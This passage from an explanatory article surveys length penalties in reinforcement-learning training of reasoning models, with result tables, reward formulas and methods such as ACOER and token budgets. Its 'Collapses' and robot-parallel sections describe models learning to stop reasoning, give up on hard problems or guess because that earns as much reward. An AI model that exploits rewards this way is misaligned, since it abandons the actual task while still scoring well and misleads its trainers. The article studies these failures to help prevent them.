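| With the 4,000-token limit | 94.2% / 1,634 | 55.6% / 3,230 |
| With limits set by difficulty | 94.2% / 1,481 | 53.9% / 2,878 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, original | 84.3% / 5,500 | 29.8% / 16,916 |
| With the 4,000-token limit | 87.0% / 1,652 | 34.4% / 3,551 |
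| With limits set by difficulty | 86.7% / 1,484 | 34.4% / 2,888 |

The 4,000-token limit shortened responses by an average of about 70 per cent or more across five tests, with no loss of accuracy on any of them. The larger model's time to answer a competition problem fell from 93 seconds to 24. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra training. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty raised its score on GSM8K from 76.3 to 85.8 per cent. At $\lambda=0.2$, responses were less than half their original length and the score was 79.5 per cent, higher than the original model's but lower than after the same training without a penalty.

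Some tasks need hardly any written reasoning. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) penalised length on a yes-or-no task about stories, whether the answer was right or wrong. Average length fell from 115 tokens to 17, while accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent. According to the paper, the same penalty would probably not suit long-form writing.

### Collapses

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems with several rewards. The simplest was a plain penalty,

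$$c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{8{,}192},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 8,192 is the most reasoning tokens the model could write in training. Another reward gave a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, but only to right answers. Lee and colleagues trained this version with two seeds. A fourth run added a length term for wrong answers with a weight of 0.01. The table shows accuracy and length on MATH-500.

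| Training step | Plain penalty | Right answers only, seed 1 | Right answers only, seed 2 | Extra term for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 400 | 86.8% / 3,279 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 |
| 800 | not given | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 68.0% / 561 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 |

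Three of the four runs collapsed. The score of the model trained with the plain penalty fell from 30 per cent to zero on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

Rescoring the models suggests that the collapsed ones were not the best available even under their own training objectives. Under the plain-penalty formula, using test figures, the original model scores about 0.68, the model at step 400 scores 0.75 and the collapsed model scores 0.66. In the collapsed run that gave the bonus only for right answers, the score falls from about 1.05 at step 400 to 0.76 at the end. These scores are approximate because the test problems differ from the training problems, but they point to a failure of training.

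Under a plain penalty, giving up can still be the best choice on hard problems. Suppose a model needs all 8,192 tokens to have a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, and using them incurs a penalty of 0.3. The expected reward for trying is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, while an immediate wrong answer receives almost zero. By the threshold formula used for robots, giving up has the higher expected reward whenever the penalty for trying is larger than the chance of success. A penalty weight that is safe on average can therefore train the model to stop attempting the problems that need the most reasoning.

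Models can also stop reasoning when training includes no length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) trained models on labelling tasks that call for subjective judgement. After about 70 steps, average reasoning length dropped sharply towards zero, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on a single example that rewarded bare answers cut responses from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps. Accuracy on several mathematics tests fell only after the responses had shortened, so a sudden drop in length can serve as an early warning.

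### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the penalty weight. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, one of 1,000 tokens and the other of 1,010. Under the plain penalty, their rewards differ by only 0.0004. The standard deviation is half of that, so the shorter answer gets $A=+1$ and the longer one gets $A=-1$. A right answer paired with a wrong one would get about the same values, so training pushes the model as strongly to save ten tokens as to answer correctly. Making the weight 30 times smaller would not change the values for the two wrong answers.

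Groups in which every answer is right have the same problem. Arora and Zanette calculate that if the rewards in such a group are spread evenly between $1-\lambda$ and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of $A=\sqrt3$ at any positive $\lambda$. They therefore don't divide by the standard deviation. When they did, length and accuracy both dropped quickly.

Such groups can be common. With 16 answers per problem, as in Lee and colleagues' training, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time gives 16 right answers in 85 per cent of groups. If it is right 20 per cent of the time, all 16 are wrong in about 3 per cent of groups. Easy problems therefore produce much of the pressure to shorten answers, even though the model may need to keep longer reasoning for hard ones.

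Lee and colleagues think that length penalties on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse. All eight runs that they classed as having such penalties collapsed, compared with one of the six others. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. As printed, the formula for the extra term rewards longer wrong answers, although Lee and colleagues assume in their analysis that it penalises them. According to the paper's list of formulas, GRPO-LEAD, a published method that collapsed, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. Lee and colleagues also say that $A$ grows without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but for two answers their formula gives 1 however close the lengths are.

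Liu and colleagues attribute more of the accuracy loss to the training method. With a 4,000-token limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily under GRPO. When they normalised rewards by the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems, instead of over each problem's group of answers, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. They also discarded problems on which all 16 answers earned the same reward. Without this step, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit, which they attribute to easy problems dominating the training.

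### Penalising only right answers

A penalty of 0.0003 points per token can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used this weight in a different reward. The table applies it to three answers to one problem, under a plain penalty and two penalties on right answers only. The last column uses Arora and Zanette's formula with $\lambda=0.2$, for a model whose right answers to this problem average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000.

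| Answer | Plain penalty | Right answers only, per token | Right answers only, with a maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The plain penalty gives the short wrong answer a higher score than the long right one. Exempting wrong answers from the penalty is not enough to fix this, because the long right answer still scores below zero. The penalty must also be capped below 1 point so that every right answer earns a positive reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the per-token version of the formula and notes that its weight must be small enough that length does not dominate the reward. According to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), training gradually collapses when responses are long enough for the penalty to dominate.

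With a maximum penalty, every right answer scores higher than any wrong one, and trying a hard problem always scores higher on average than giving up, provided that the model has some chance of success. But the reward does not set a minimum accuracy, so a less accurate model can still score higher overall. If the model in the example is right 90 per cent of the time with 4,000 tokens and 80 per cent with 1,000, the long answers score $0.9\times0.82\approx0.74$ on average and the short ones score $0.8\times0.95\approx0.76$.

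Arora and Zanette's penalty compares the length of each answer with the model's current average. As the model's answers get shorter, the average falls, and the same reward then favours even shorter ones. A fixed length limit gives no reason to shorten answers that already fit within it.

### Adding the penalty late

The Kimi developers found that a length penalty could slow the early part of training, so they trained without one at first, then added it at a constant weight. To make a version with shorter answers, they picked a model that already balanced accuracy and length well and trained it again with the penalty and a much lower token limit.

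Waiting until a model can solve problems before penalising length does not guarantee that it will keep solving them. Lee and colleagues started from a model that was right 88.8 per cent of the time, and most of their penalised runs still collapsed, as some of Gillen and Byl's working walkers did.

They then tried adjusting the weight according to accuracy, much as Schumacher and colleagues did for simulated walking. Their method, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to right answers and proceeds as follows:

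1. Start with a weight of 0.02 and leave it there for 200 steps.
2. Compare recent accuracy with accuracy 100 steps earlier.
3. If accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points or more, cut the weight by 5 per cent. Otherwise raise it by 2 per cent, up to a maximum of 0.5.
4. Measure length against 85 per cent of the recent average for right answers, but never against fewer than 512 tokens.

After 1,200 steps, the model solved 88.4 per cent of MATH-500 problems and used 2,134 tokens, 62 per cent fewer than before. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues report a single run of ACOER. With an ordinary penalty, one seed collapsed and the other did not, so more seeds would be needed to show that ACOER prevents collapse.

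*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simpler precaution used in training the model Light-R1. Its developers limited the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

### Scaling the penalty to difficulty

A penalty per token weighs most heavily on hard problems, which tend to need longer answers. Arora and Zanette partly avoid this by comparing each answer only with other correct answers to the same problem. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduced the adaptive length penalty, whose weight depends on how often the model solves the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares it with other methods.

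In a simple version, the penalty's weight could be 0.2 times the model's success rate. The weight would then be 0.18 for a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time and 0.02 for one it solves 10 per cent of the time. If shorter reasoning starts to cause mistakes, the success rate falls and the penalty weakens. But the model may have a high success rate on a problem only because it reasons at length, and this method would penalise that reasoning heavily until mistakes appeared.

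The difficulty-based limits of Liu and colleagues work similarly. They cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average length by another 10 per cent, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 1.7 points.

### Fixing a token budget

Aggarwal and Welleck state a budget of $n$ tokens in each problem, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", and reward

$$c-0.0003\,|n-\ell| .$$

An empty response to that request earns −0.6, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens earns zero, and a correct answer of the same length earns 1. The model therefore loses reward by stopping early. But a correct answer of 500 tokens earns only 0.55, even if the problem needed no more.

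A second phase of training uses the budget as a maximum. A right answer earns

$$0.5+0.0003\,(n-\ell),$$

clipped to between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and the weight is unchanged, a right answer earns 0.5 at 2,000 tokens and 0.8 at 1,000. Exceeding the budget slightly loses little, but an answer that exceeds it by about 1,670 tokens earns no more than a wrong one.

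The model from the first phase kept its average length within about 3 per cent of the budget on mathematics problems, and within 20 to 40 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of task. Accuracy rose with the budget. At about 540 tokens, the model from the second phase solved 78.3 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 73.4 per cent for a model of similar size that had not learned long reasoning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both phases in a larger development project, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

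A budget lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up for speed on each problem, so the developer does not have to fix that trade-off in training. The user still has to know roughly how much reasoning a problem needs.

### Where the parallel with robots holds

These rewards penalise length as a robot's reward penalises effort, and the threshold weight is again lower for harder tasks. Models can also collapse at weights where a better policy exists, as the Minitaur probably did.

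A walker can collect a survival bonus by standing still, but a short wrong answer earns nothing for correctness. The closest equivalent to the survival bonus is the extra point that Lee and colleagues give any response in the right format, even a wrong one. When two responses both earn this point, it cancels out of the comparison between them, as the survival bonus does when the penalty is subtracted.

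Guessing is more like standing still, because it earns reward without reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a blind guess is right about half the time. Kimi's developers therefore left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and removed other problems that a model could answer within eight attempts without reasoning. A robotics engineer can raise the reward for walking relative to standing, but has no equivalent way to remove the problems on which standing still succeeds.

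The parallel is weakest where a task needs little reasoning. A model can fully answer a simple sum in ten tokens, so a very short response is not by itself evidence of collapse. To distinguish collapse from appropriate brevity, a developer has to check accuracy separately at each level of difficulty, because a model can keep solving easy problems after it stops solving hard ones.
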